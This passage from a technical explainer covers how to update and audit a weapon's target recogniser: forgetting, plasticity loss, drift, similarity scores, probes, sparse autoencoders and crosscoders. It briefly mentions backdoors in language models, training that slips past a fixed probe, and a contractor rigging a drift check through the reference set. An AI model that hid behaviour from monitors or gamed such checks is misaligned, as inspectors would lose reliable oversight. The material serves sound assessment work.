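Here $r_1(x)$ is the pattern that image $x$ produced after the first task, $r_\theta(x)$ is the pattern it produces now, and $N$ is the mean squared size of the old patterns. The brackets stand for an average over the recorded images and the anchored layers.

For the bus, this penalty would hold the pattern 0.1, 0, 0.9 in place. The weights that produce the pattern could still change if their effects on it cancelled out, and the penalty does not constrain later layers. The weight on tracks comes after the representation, so no vehicle's pattern changed when the engineers raised that weight to 3.2. An anchor on the representation alone would therefore not have prevented the error on trucks.

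An older method, Less Forgetting Learning, deals with this by also freezing the final layer for the old task. In Li and Hoiem's comparison on the scenes-to-birds test, its accuracy was 0.7 points higher than distillation's on scenes but 1.7 points lower on birds.

### How the methods change a network internally

Si and Qin asked whether each method leaves its own pattern of representational drift, which is cumulative change in a task's internal representations while performance on that task stays the same. If performance also falls, the network is forgetting.

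Their main experiment used ResNet-18, a common image classifier. The network learned 100 ImageNet classes in 20 successive tasks of five classes each. After each task they saved the network and showed it the same held-out images from the first task. They compared unprotected training against EWC, Learning without Forgetting, and replay with 300 stored images per class, and trained ten networks for each condition. They also replaced batch normalisation with a kind that keeps no running averages, because shifts in those averages could have been mistaken for drift.

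Without protection, the networks learned each new task but quickly lost the earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) kept the representations nearly frozen, but the networks learned later tasks poorly. Learning without Forgetting fell between these two in both stability and learning of later tasks. Replay gave the best retention overall, but the representations of the first task's images still moved further with every additional task. Later layers changed faster than early ones. Images of the same class still clustered together, so the change was far from random.

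The second experiment used a recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward from one moment to the next. The network had 256 internal units and learned 18 simple tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition, such as responding in the direction of a stimulus or opposite to it. When it replayed 300 stored trials per old task, accuracy stayed at 0.95 or higher in almost every test. The exceptions included tests of responding towards the stimulus just after the network had begun learning to respond in the opposite direction.

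The network's internal activity still changed substantially. Si and Qin correlated the network's whole path through a trial with the path an earlier version took on the same trial. A correlation of 1 would mean the paths had the same shape, and it fell to 0.59 between the versions furthest apart. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than its timing within the trial (about 0.43). EWC and Learning without Forgetting did not work reliably enough in this network for Si and Qin to report their drift, so the ranking of methods is based only on the image classifier.

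These results suggest that an assessor should not treat internal change as proof of lost knowledge, because a network trained with replay can keep giving the right answers while computing them in a noticeably different way.

Si and Qin then tested whether they could suppress drift. They added the representation penalty to replay in the image classifier, anchoring its last two stages, and increased the penalty's strength in steps. Drift decreased and accuracy on the first task held up, but accuracy on newly introduced tasks fell. Replay alone had already kept accuracy on the first task high, so the anchor made the network's representations more stable without clearly improving its answers. That stability could still be worth the lost accuracy on new tasks if inspectors rely on reading the representations.

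The comparison between methods is weaker evidence than the anchoring experiment. Si and Qin did not match the methods for retention, new learning or how far the weights moved, and they describe the comparison as qualitative. They ran EWC at one very strong setting and treat it as an example of a frozen network. The two-weight example also freezes at $\lambda = 100$, so a gentler setting might have learned more and drifted more. Si and Qin also used the same task order throughout.

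The anchoring penalty changes the whole training problem, so it may hamper learning for reasons other than the loss of drift. Si and Qin do not rule out an anchor that suppresses drift with less harm to learning. They also leave open whether drift helps a network learn or merely accompanies the weight changes that learning needs. Van der Veldt and colleagues lean towards the second view and call drift a by-product.

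For a weapon, the most important limitation may be that the tests identified each image's task for the network, so it only had to choose among that task's five classes. If "bus" belonged to one task and "tank" to another, the network could never label a bus as a tank, however similar its representations of the two had become. Li and Hoiem's old and new tasks likewise had separate outputs. A vehicle recogniser has to choose among all its classes at once, so good retention in these experiments is weak evidence that it would avoid the error that matters most, labelling a bus as a tank.

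### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning with no anchor at all. Psychologists described this around 2000, but it received wide attention only after Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear network or worse, although the tasks were no harder.

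This differs from forgetting, because the networks were failing at what they were currently learning. The difference is clear in another of the paper's experiments, in which a network learned 100 classes of image, five at a time, while continuing to train on all the old ones. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and it finished 5% less accurate.

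One likely cause is dormant units, which respond to almost no input. A dormant unit has almost no effect on the output, so training barely corrects it and it stays dormant. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two more possible causes. Training algorithms often carry momentum from earlier steps, and momentum from an old task can push the weights in the wrong direction on a new one. Normalisation layers can also make a network's output independent of the overall size of some weights. Those weights grow during training, so each step changes them proportionally less, until learning stalls.

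No single cause so far explains the loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of eight sizes on eight languages in rotation, and tested at intervals how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at it. The decline began later in larger models, but by the paper's fitted formula, doubling a model's size delays the onset by only about 77%. Three small models also lost plasticity when trained on a mix of all eight languages from the start, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole explanation. No internal measurement, including that of dormant units, tracked the loss in every model.

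Forgetting and loss of plasticity may be connected. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, measured effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which a network's activity or weights vary. They found that forgetting was strongly related to a collapse in effective rank under ordinary training, distillation and replay. They suggest that a network with no room for new features has to overwrite old ones, though a correlation can't establish that.

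The *Nature* results may also exaggerate the problem for networks in ordinary use. Liu and Mou (2026) point out in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* that the standard tests switch tasks abruptly. In one of their own tests, the labels on images of digits were random and changed with every task, and a network without countermeasures fell from perfect training accuracy to guessing within 50 tasks. When Liu and Mou blended each set of labels into the next in small steps, the network kept learning almost perfectly. The seasons and, for the most part, an army's vehicles change gradually, but crews can put tyres on every tank within days. For abrupt changes, Liu and Mou recommend training on a mixture of old and new examples and gradually increasing the share of new ones, which engineers could do with a replay store.

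A recogniser that engineers retrain a few times a year would take centuries to reach 2,000 updates, and Dohare and colleagues say the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. But in their 100-class experiment it appeared after only eight additions, so a developer who keeps updating the same network should at least compare it with a fresh one occasionally. A weapon that learned continuously in the field could go through many more changes, and nobody there would make that comparison.

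To preserve plasticity, Dohare and colleagues keep resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values. This worked in their experiments, apparently indefinitely. The method measures a unit's usefulness by a running average of its recent contribution, and a unit that responds mainly to ambulances may contribute almost nothing for months. In a weapon, resetting that unit could remove knowledge that matters because the occasion is rare. Penalties that keep all the weights small also helped in many of the experiments, and they don't affect rare knowledge in particular. Neither remedy prevents forgetting, as van der Veldt and colleagues note, so engineers would have to combine either one with replay or something similar.

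Dohare and colleagues say the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new. This avoids both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but testers then have to start again with a new set of weights.

### Anchoring "bus" and learning "disguised tank"

In the recogniser, the weight on windows is important because of ordinary buses, and the weight on tracks is important because of trucks. If a firm anchor holds both weights in place, only the weight on tubes can change as the network learns about disguised tanks. For these tanks to score above 2, as they must, that weight has to rise from 2 to about 3.9.

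A bus with a pipe on its roof and most of its curtains drawn produces 0.8 for tubes, 0 for tracks and 0.3 for windows. The approved version scores it 0.7, well below the threshold. If the weight on tubes rises above about 3.6, the weapon classifies this bus as a tank. An anchor that protects the bus therefore leaves the disguised tank's score at 1.9, and the weapon still misses it.

A looser anchor would allow a solution. With 3.5 on tubes and 2 on tracks, the disguised tank scores 2.1, the truck 1.6 and the bus 1.9. All three labels are right, but the bus's margin has shrunk from 1.3 to 0.1, so a slightly longer pipe would now cause a mistake. A test that counted only correct labels would not detect this change. A large network has far more room to find solutions with better margins, but nobody can tell in advance whether a particular anchor leaves enough room, and Si and Qin's results suggest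 that a strong one may not.

Developers could reasonably accept some missed tanks in exchange for a firm anchor on civilian vehicles. They would then need to disclose this, because soldiers who believe an update has taught the weapon to recognise disguised tanks may rely on it to do so.

Anchors preserve old errors too. The bus with boarded-up windows and a pipe on its roof scored 2.4 in the approved version, so the weapon already classified it as a tank. EWC protects the weights behind that answer just as it protects those behind correct ones. Distillation would make the wrong answer a training target if such a bus appeared among the new images. A penalty on the representation would preserve a pattern in which the bus looks like a tank. In the compromise above, the bus's score rises to 3.95, so the error is more firmly established.

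Replay is the exception, because its targets come from people's labels instead of the old network's behaviour. If someone has photographed such a bus, labelled it correctly and put it in the store, training will lower the bus's score. Inspectors can also look through the stored photographs and notice that none show ambulances, which they could not learn from a list of importances. Where the old images are available, replay seems the best basis for updating a recogniser between missions, perhaps with a mild penalty on the weights or representations.

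None of these methods gives a guarantee, because each adds a penalty to the loss that a large enough gain on the new task can always outweigh. (Hard limits on how far the weights may move are a different technique, and engineers can prove things about them.) Developers who anchor a network should expect fewer unwanted changes, but they still have to check for them. With replay, they should also expect the network's internal representations to have changed, even where every old answer has stayed the same.

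## Measuring change in internal representations

An assessor may want to know how much an updated recogniser's representations have changed, even if its answers are still right, as they were for Si and Qin's replay networks. A large change could be an early sign of trouble, and it could also make inspection tools fitted to the old version less reliable.

The assessor first sets aside a fixed set of images, called the reference set. The assessor runs the approved version of the network on these images and records the activity of a chosen layer in a table $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. For each later version, the assessor records the same layer's activity on the same images in a table $Y$. The assessor then reduces the difference between the tables to one number and investigates if it crosses an alarm threshold.

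The threshold needs a baseline, because some change in the representations is harmless. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) counts a difference as detectable only if it is larger than the difference between networks that share a design and training data but start from different random weights. This is probably too lenient for updates, since a network usually resembles its updated version more than one trained separately. An assessor could instead retrain the approved network 20 times on its old data, in a different random order each time, and set the threshold at the largest change. A later update that is as harmless as these retrainings would have a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding the threshold.

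### Cosine similarity, Procrustes distance and CKA

Cosine similarity compares the patterns $x$ and $y$ that one image produces in the two versions:

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two patterns is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The assessor averages it over the reference set. The assessor needs to compare each version with the approved one as well as with its predecessor, because small changes add up. If ten updates each rotate a pattern by 6 degrees in the same direction, the similarity is 0.995 between successive versions but only 0.5 between the approved version and the last.

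Cosine similarity assumes that each unit keeps its role. If two units swap places, and the weights leading out of them swap too, every output stays the same but the cosine similarity falls. Procrustes distance avoids this by first rotating or reflecting one table to fit the other as closely as possible, and then measuring what is left:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert Y - XR \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2 \lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$$

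Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. Assessors normally subtract each column's mean and scale each table so that its $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is 1, which keeps the distance between 0 (a perfect fit) and 2.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on pairs of images. It takes the similarity between every two images in one network and checks whether the other network has the same pattern of similarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give its linear form as

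$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

with each column's mean again subtracted. A value of 1 means that the two patterns of similarities match, apart from overall scale. CKA needs at least two images, because a single row minus its own mean is zero. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that ignores rotation and uniform scaling, since neither seems to change what a network has learned. It became popular because it could match up corresponding layers in separately trained networks, which several older measures could not do reliably.

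### A large rotation and a small step

Suppose a layer has two units. A tank produces the pattern (1, 0) and a bus produces (−1, 0). The readout, the weights that turn the pattern into a score, is also (1, 0), so the tank scores 1. An inspector has separately trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads one concept from the network's activity, and its weights are also (1, 0).

An update then rotates the patterns and the readout by 60 degrees. The tank's pattern and the readout both become (0.5, 0.87), so the score is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as before. The unchanged probe now gives 0.5, which is also the cosine similarity between the old and new patterns. For CKA, the numerator is 4 and each factor in the denominator is 2, so the result is exactly 1.

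The results are different if the update rotates only one of the two:

| What the update rotates | Tank's score | Fixed probe | Cosine similarity | Procrustes distance | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and readout | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Patterns only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Readout only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An assessor using cosine similarity would flag the first update, even though it did not change the weapon's decisions. The second update halved the tank's score, but an assessor using CKA or Procrustes distance would approve it. No measure of this layer can detect the third update, because the change occurs after the layer. Raising the recogniser's weight on tracks was such a change.

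A small movement can also matter more than a large one. The truck with the pattern 0.72, 0.57, 0.1 scored 1.995 against a threshold of 2. If an update strengthens the signal for tubes by 1.5% in every image, the truck's score rises to 2.017 and the weapon labels it a tank. Yet the cosine similarity between the truck's patterns before and after the update is 0.99997, and linear CKA over the truck, an ordinary tank and an ordinary bus stays above 0.999. *POUR* (2025) proves that CKA remains close to 1 under mild stretching of individual channels and presents this as a strength. That is reasonable for comparing what two networks have learned in general, but a weapon's action depends on which side of the threshold each image's score falls.

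### What drift is and what causes it

Neuroscientists began to speak of representational drift after they followed the same neurons for weeks and found that their responses changed while the animals' behaviour stayed stable. In their December 2025 review, van der Veldt and colleagues call a change drift only if performance stays stable, in both brains and artificial networks. If performance improves or deteriorates as the representations change, they call it learning or forgetting. They recommend measuring over long periods and at many points to distinguish drift from noise, where activity fluctuates and then returns to its old pattern.

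The review's formula is stricter than its wording because it requires the outputs themselves to stay the same. An update that introduces as many labelling errors as it corrects, as one of Rane's 8-bit conversions nearly did, could pass as drift under the wording but not under the formula. Assessors should use the formula because they are looking for the new errors.

Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest causes of drift besides the adjustments that replay makes. Training can move the weights among settings that perform equally well, even when there is nothing new to learn. Resetting units to preserve plasticity would probably add to the drift. New tasks sped up drift in one study of artificial networks, but exposure to new environments slowed it down in mice.

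A weapon that kept learning in the field could also drift because much of what its camera films is irrelevant to whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that kept learning from a steady stream of inputs after reaching their best performance. Each input had a part that mattered to the task and a part that the network had learned to ignore. In the simplest network, once the weights have reached a solution, an input with only one of these parts doesn't change them, but an input with both moves them slightly away from that solution. Further training pulls the weights back to a solution, though not necessarily the same one, so over time the representation rotates while performance stays the same.

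For a two-layer network that learns from labelled examples, the approximate rate of drift in a simplified case is

$$D \approx \frac{\eta^3 \gamma^4}{16}\,(k-1)\left(k + 2 + \frac{(n-k)\,\lambda}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ the strength of weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero. The input has $n$ independent directions, of which the task uses $k$. Each of the others has variance $\lambda$, compared with 1 for those that matter. With $n = 1{,}000$, $k = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the irrelevant directions contribute 49.5 of the 61.5 in the last bracket, or about 80% of the drift. Halving the learning rate would cut the total to an eighth. Stronger weight decay raises it steeply, which is awkward because penalties of this kind helped to preserve plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' experiments.

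Pashakhanloo derived these rates only for linear networks with small learning rates and inputs with fixed statistics. One simulation used a small nonlinear network that had to report a position on a ring from two useful inputs and six noisy ones. The positions its hidden units responded to changed gradually, and changed faster when the noise was stronger. The similarity between the patterns for any two positions remained stable, so linear CKA would have stayed near 1 while cosine similarity fell.

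This mechanism seems plausible for a weapon that learns online, though nobody can predict a real recogniser's drift from it. Tanks filmed against many backgrounds could shift the weapon's representation of tanks even if it learned nothing new about them. An hour of empty road might matter less, since in the simplest network the tank and the background have to appear in the same image to cause drift. An alarm based on cosine similarity would probably go off eventually even if nothing were wrong.

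### Whether similarity scores predict behaviour

Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to damage. They took the last layer of a language model and deleted its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies, starting with those along which it varies least. After each deletion they trained a simple classifier on what remained. CKA crossed their threshold only when 97% of the components were gone and the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance crossed the threshold when about 85% were gone and accuracy was 70%.

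CKA falls much more when the largest components are deleted first. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed only the largest component from a representation, and CKA fell to 0.27. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to CKA's formula, which adds up squared singular values, whereas Procrustes distance uses the values themselves. Suppose the recogniser's activity varies ten times as much in one direction as in another, and the weaker direction separates ambulances from other vans. If an update erases the weaker direction completely, CKA falls only to 0.99995. The Procrustes distance rises to 0.01, which is still small but about 200 times as large as the change in CKA.

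CKA can also raise false alarms. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proved that moving a subset of the patterns far enough in one direction can make CKA fall sharply, even if the same classifier still separates the classes with the same margins. In a test on an image network's last hidden layer, CKA fell towards 0 although one linear classifier could label both the original and the shifted patterns with over 90% accuracy. Moving the pattern for a single image out of 10,000 had a similar effect, though it had to move much further.

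Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its own layers while keeping its outputs. Making the chart of these values resemble a Christmas tree lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.5%. More recently, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have low CKA with one another still behaved very similarly, and concludes that functional differences have to be measured in the outputs. Davari and colleagues don't reject CKA, and they accept that some of these distortions may not arise in many applications. Their warning applies especially to models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, which would include an update that a ministry buys from a contractor.

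In *ReSi*, the broadest comparison so far, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) put 24 similarity measures through six tests on image, language and graph networks. In one test, they trained ten copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also gave less similar outputs. For ResNet-18 on 100 classes of image, the correlation was 0.30 for CKA and 0.24 for Procrustes distance, and the best measure reached only 0.45. Larger differences were much easier to detect. CKA perfectly separated image networks trained on correct labels from those trained on partly or wholly random labels. It also perfectly separated networks that had learned to rely to different degrees on an artificial clue in the picture.

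No measure was best in all cases. CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images. For images, the best measure overall was Jaccard similarity, which is the overlap between an image's nearest neighbours in the two networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two networks can rank all distances between images in the same order, and therefore give every image the same neighbours, while their CKA is close to zero. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) tested newer measures on the same benchmark and also found their performance "very task-dependent".

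Theory suggests only a loose connection between a network's representations and its function. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with almost arbitrary representations, and that the same representations can support different functions. They found a perfect solution to a classification task whose hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant. Networks that must tolerate small random errors in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task, so a change in the similarities between images would be more informative. A recogniser converted to 8-bit weights has to tolerate errors of roughly this kind, but nobody seems to have tested whether that makes its similarity scores more trustworthy.

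In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, in the sense that the best possible readouts could extract the same information from both representations. This does not contradict the second row of the table, where a new readout could restore the tank's score to 1, but the installed readout, which the weapon uses, gives 0.5.

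Most of these experiments compare networks trained separately or altered on purpose. An update usually starts from the approved weights, so the scores might track behaviour better or worse in that case. Evidence from successive versions of a target recogniser would be far more useful, but none seems to be public.

### What an alarm can mean

An alarm means that the activity produced by these images has changed more than it usually does under harmless retraining. It does not show that the recogniser has forgotten anything, and with replay most useful updates might set it off. The absence of an alarm does not prove safety either, as the truck that crossed the threshold shows. The sensible next step after an alarm is to compare the outputs, which takes almost no extra computation because every version has already processed the whole reference set. Changed scores on those images are direct evidence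 of changed behaviour, including shrinking margins that have not yet produced a wrong label.

Representation scores would be most useful if they could predict changes on images outside the reference set. Ding and colleagues found some evidence of such predictive power in language models that differed only in the last stage of training. Differences in Procrustes distance on ordinary sentences had a rank correlation of 0.55 with differences in accuracy on a set of misleading ones. But for 100 image networks tested on 19 kinds of corrupted picture, the average correlation was 0.06 for Procrustes distance and 0.04 for CKA. Fog, dust and camera noise are more like these corruptions than like misleading sentences, so a reference set of clear photographs is unlikely to show how an updated weapon will behave in bad conditions.

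The set also has to be large. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images, and that a version focused on near neighbours needed 30,000. Raju notes that uncorrected CKA can be spuriously high when there are too few images and many units. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) gives a formula that reduces this inflation. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a way to calculate CKA in small batches, which makes memory less of an obstacle.

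But the average over a large set can hide a change in a rare class. If 20 of 10,000 images show ambulances, and their cosine similarity falls to 0.5 while all the others stay at 1, the average is still 0.999. Assessors should therefore calculate scores for each class and look at the images whose representations changed most. They should also choose images where a mistake would matter most, instead of sampling whatever the camera usually films. These include ambulances, buses in rubble, disguised tanks and the close calls that Rane used to check converted networks. A set collected before the enemy started putting tyres on tanks contains no such tanks. If assessors add some later, they also need to run the approved version on them to get a baseline.

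Developers should not have access to the reference set. If they used its images for replay or to penalize changes in representations, training would keep the network's representations of those images in particular stable, and a low drift score would be little evidence of stability on other images. A contractor under pressure to deliver could do this deliberately. Keeping the images secret makes this harder, but the assessor must then be able to run the network independently and record its internal activity, and a supplier may be reluctant to give that access.

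If an alarm based on cosine similarity goes off, inspectors should recheck any probe fitted to the approved version before they rely on it again, even if every output is unchanged. In the rotation example, a probe that counted readings above 0.6 as "tank" would no longer have detected the tank, although the recogniser still gave the tank a score of 1.

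## Reading what a changed network represents

A similarity score can show an assessor that the recogniser's internal activity has changed, but not whether the change concerns windows, caterpillar tracks or the colour of the road. Interpretability tools link patterns of activity to concepts people can name, so an inspector could use them to try to check whether an updated network still relies on the concepts it used at approval. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a legal article, urges states to build some interpretability into weapons during development. Most of the technical evidence on these tools comes from language models, with much less from vision networks like the recogniser.

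### Probes and interventions

To build a probe for windows, an inspector records a layer's activity $h$ on images with and without windows. The simplest method then subtracts one average pattern from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{windows}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no windows}}$$

The probe detects windows when $v \cdot h$ is above some threshold. If it works on new images, the layer contains information about windows, but later layers may not use it.

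Suppose a bus in rubble, with a pipe on its roof and some of its curtains drawn, produces values of 0.8 for tubes, 0.4 for tracks and 0.5 for windows. The approved version scores it 0.7. An update then weakens the weight on windows from −3 to −0.3. These values stay the same, so the probe still detects the windows, but the score rises to 2.05 and the weapon labels the bus a tank.

An intervention would expose this. The inspector changes the activity inside the network and observes what happens to the output. If $v$ has length 1, then

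$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\, v$$

removes whatever the activity contains along $v$. Removing the signal for windows raises the bus's score in the approved version from 0.7 to 2.2, so the windows were the only thing keeping this bus from being labelled a tank. In the updated version the same intervention adds just 0.15.

In a real network, the inspector must first find the right direction, and a direction that works in a probe may not be the one that drives behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 language models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. They pushed the models' activity along a direction built in the same way as a published probe for such behaviour, but this worked no better than using random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but an inspector would not normally know the trigger.

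### Reusing a probe after an update

In the earlier rotation example, the old probe missed the tank because its threshold was 0.6. With a threshold of 0, it would still have labelled both vehicles correctly, since its output was 0.5 for the tank and −0.5 for the bus. A probe can still classify correctly after a large rotation if the two classes start far apart.

Something like this seems to happen in language models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests trained on a base model still worked on a version that had learned to reason by distillation, even though the relevant direction had moved. The paper also cites 2025 work by Shrivastava and Holtzman, whose probes often still worked on models tuned to follow instructions.

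Other updates disrupt probes more. According to *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), probes usually have to be retrained when a developer replaces the underlying model. The paper tests whether unlabelled text can substitute for that retraining. Probes based on the simple difference between averages transferred best, matching or beating a more carefully fitted classifier. Aligning two models' activity more closely did not necessarily make the probes transfer better.

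An assessor with a labelled reference set can refit the probe and also run the old one for comparison. If the old probe fails and the refitted one works, the concept is still readable but its representation has moved. If both fail, that layer probably no longer separates the concept in any simple way. Developers should not have the assessor's probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe can shift the representation so that the probe no longer detects the concept. When the researchers instead kept updating the probe during training, a new probe fitted afterwards could still find the concept.

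### Sparse autoencoders

A probe covers only the concepts an inspector thought to look for. If the recogniser has learned to associate tanks with snow, probes for tubes, tracks and windows will not reveal it.

Researchers long considered it hopeless to interpret a network by looking at each unit in turn. Anthropic (2023) argued that individual units, also called neurons, are not natural parts for humans to interpret. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several of them. Suppose two neurons represent tubes as (1, 0), tracks as (−0.5, 0.87) and windows as (−0.5, −0.87). A bus with a windows signal of 0.9 produces (−0.45, −0.78), which can be recognized as 0.9 times the windows direction only by reading both numbers together.

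A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions without labels. It describes each pattern of activity $a$ as a sum of a few features, chosen from a long list:

$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \mu \sum_j |z_j|$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the input activates it, and $b$ is a constant. The first part of the loss keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most of the $z_j$ to zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Inspectors then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

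Features seem well suited to comparing versions of a network. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) studied a language model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning on mathematical problems mainly changed a small subset of features tied to particular abilities. An inspector might be able to read a short list of changed features in an afternoon.

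The easiest way to get the list is to train an autoencoder on the approved version and apply it unchanged to later ones. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a small Gemma model from Google, on the grounds that any difference in a fixed autoencoder's output must come from the network. One design in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) similarly applies a fixed autoencoder with 256 features to average activity on 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint. The difference does come from the network, but a feature's label may no longer fit after the update. If the representation has rotated, the old "windows" direction may now pick up a mixture of windows and something else.

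How badly the old autoencoder fits depends on how the network was changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested language models after pruning, which sets some weights to zero so that a network needs less computation. On one Gemma model, the original autoencoder left 1.1% of the variation in activity unexplained before pruning. After a careful method had removed half the weights, it left 2.4% unexplained, and after a cruder method, 7.7%. With the cruder method, the average number of active features also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A weapon maker who compresses a recogniser for small hardware could have the same problem.

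Repeated training makes the problem worse. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), language models went through five generations of training on their own output, and autoencoders from before the process fitted each later generation less well. This is a reasonable analogue for a weapon that learns in the field from its own labels. In the Gemma models, the problem was small in an early layer and much larger deeper in the network. Training the old autoencoder further restored most of its ability to reconstruct the network's activity. But in Pythia, the other model family, the few most relevant features remained worse at identifying a concept than before, although the full set did as well as ever. The information was still there but spread over more features, so an inspector who trusted the good reconstruction could still misread what an individual feature meant. Each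 model family was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

There is less evidence for vision. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used an autoencoder to restrain the fine-tuning of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Before fine-tuning, CLIP labelled a photograph of a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature was the most active. Afterwards it labelled the photograph correctly. The schooner and pirate ship features were both still present, but the pirate ship feature now ranked first. An inspector checking only for the schooner feature would have found it in both versions. The reordering corrected an error, but in a vehicle recogniser it could just as easily create one. The method is designed to preserve general features, and the paper reports that standard fine-tuning alters the representation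 much more.

### Crosscoders

With two separate autoencoders, an inspector has to work out which features in one list correspond to which in the other. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list for both versions:

$$h^{\text{old}} \approx b^{\text{old}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad h^{\text{new}} \approx b^{\text{new}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

A given input activates feature $j$ by the same amount, $f_j$, in the old and new versions of the network, but the feature has a separate direction in each, $d_j^{\text{old}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$. The update seems to have added the feature if $d_j^{\text{old}}$ is almost zero in length, and to have removed it if $d_j^{\text{new}}$ is.

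*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this reading can be badly wrong. The original crosscoder penalises the length of every direction, which can erase weak ones. Suppose the approved recogniser responds to tyres with a strength of 0.3 and the updated one with a strength of 1. For an input with $f_j = 1$, the crosscoder sets the length $d$ to minimise $(a - d)^2 + \mu d$, where $a$ is the true strength. The solution is $a - \mu/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\mu = 0.8$, the updated version gets 0.6 and the approved version gets 0. The inspector would conclude that the update had introduced the response to tyres, when it had only strengthened it. The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to represent one shared concept with different features for each version.

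Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, at one middle layer. The original method produced 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. When they checked how well each feature could also explain the base model's activity, they found that most were not exclusive. A variant that keeps only the strongest features, without penalising length, largely avoided the problem. Its chat-only features had sensible meanings, such as a user stating something false or reasons for refusing a request.

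They then tested how much of the behaviour change the features explained. They fed the base model's middle-layer activity into the chat model's later layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Substituting everything the crosscoder had captured about the chat model closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. But over whole answers, substituting only the activity the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct worked slightly better. So an inspector could read every feature on the list and still miss much of what the update had done.

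Minder and colleagues also say that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This matters for the recogniser because a tank feature that now responds to tyres is far more alarming than a new feature that represents tyres.

### Traces of narrow training

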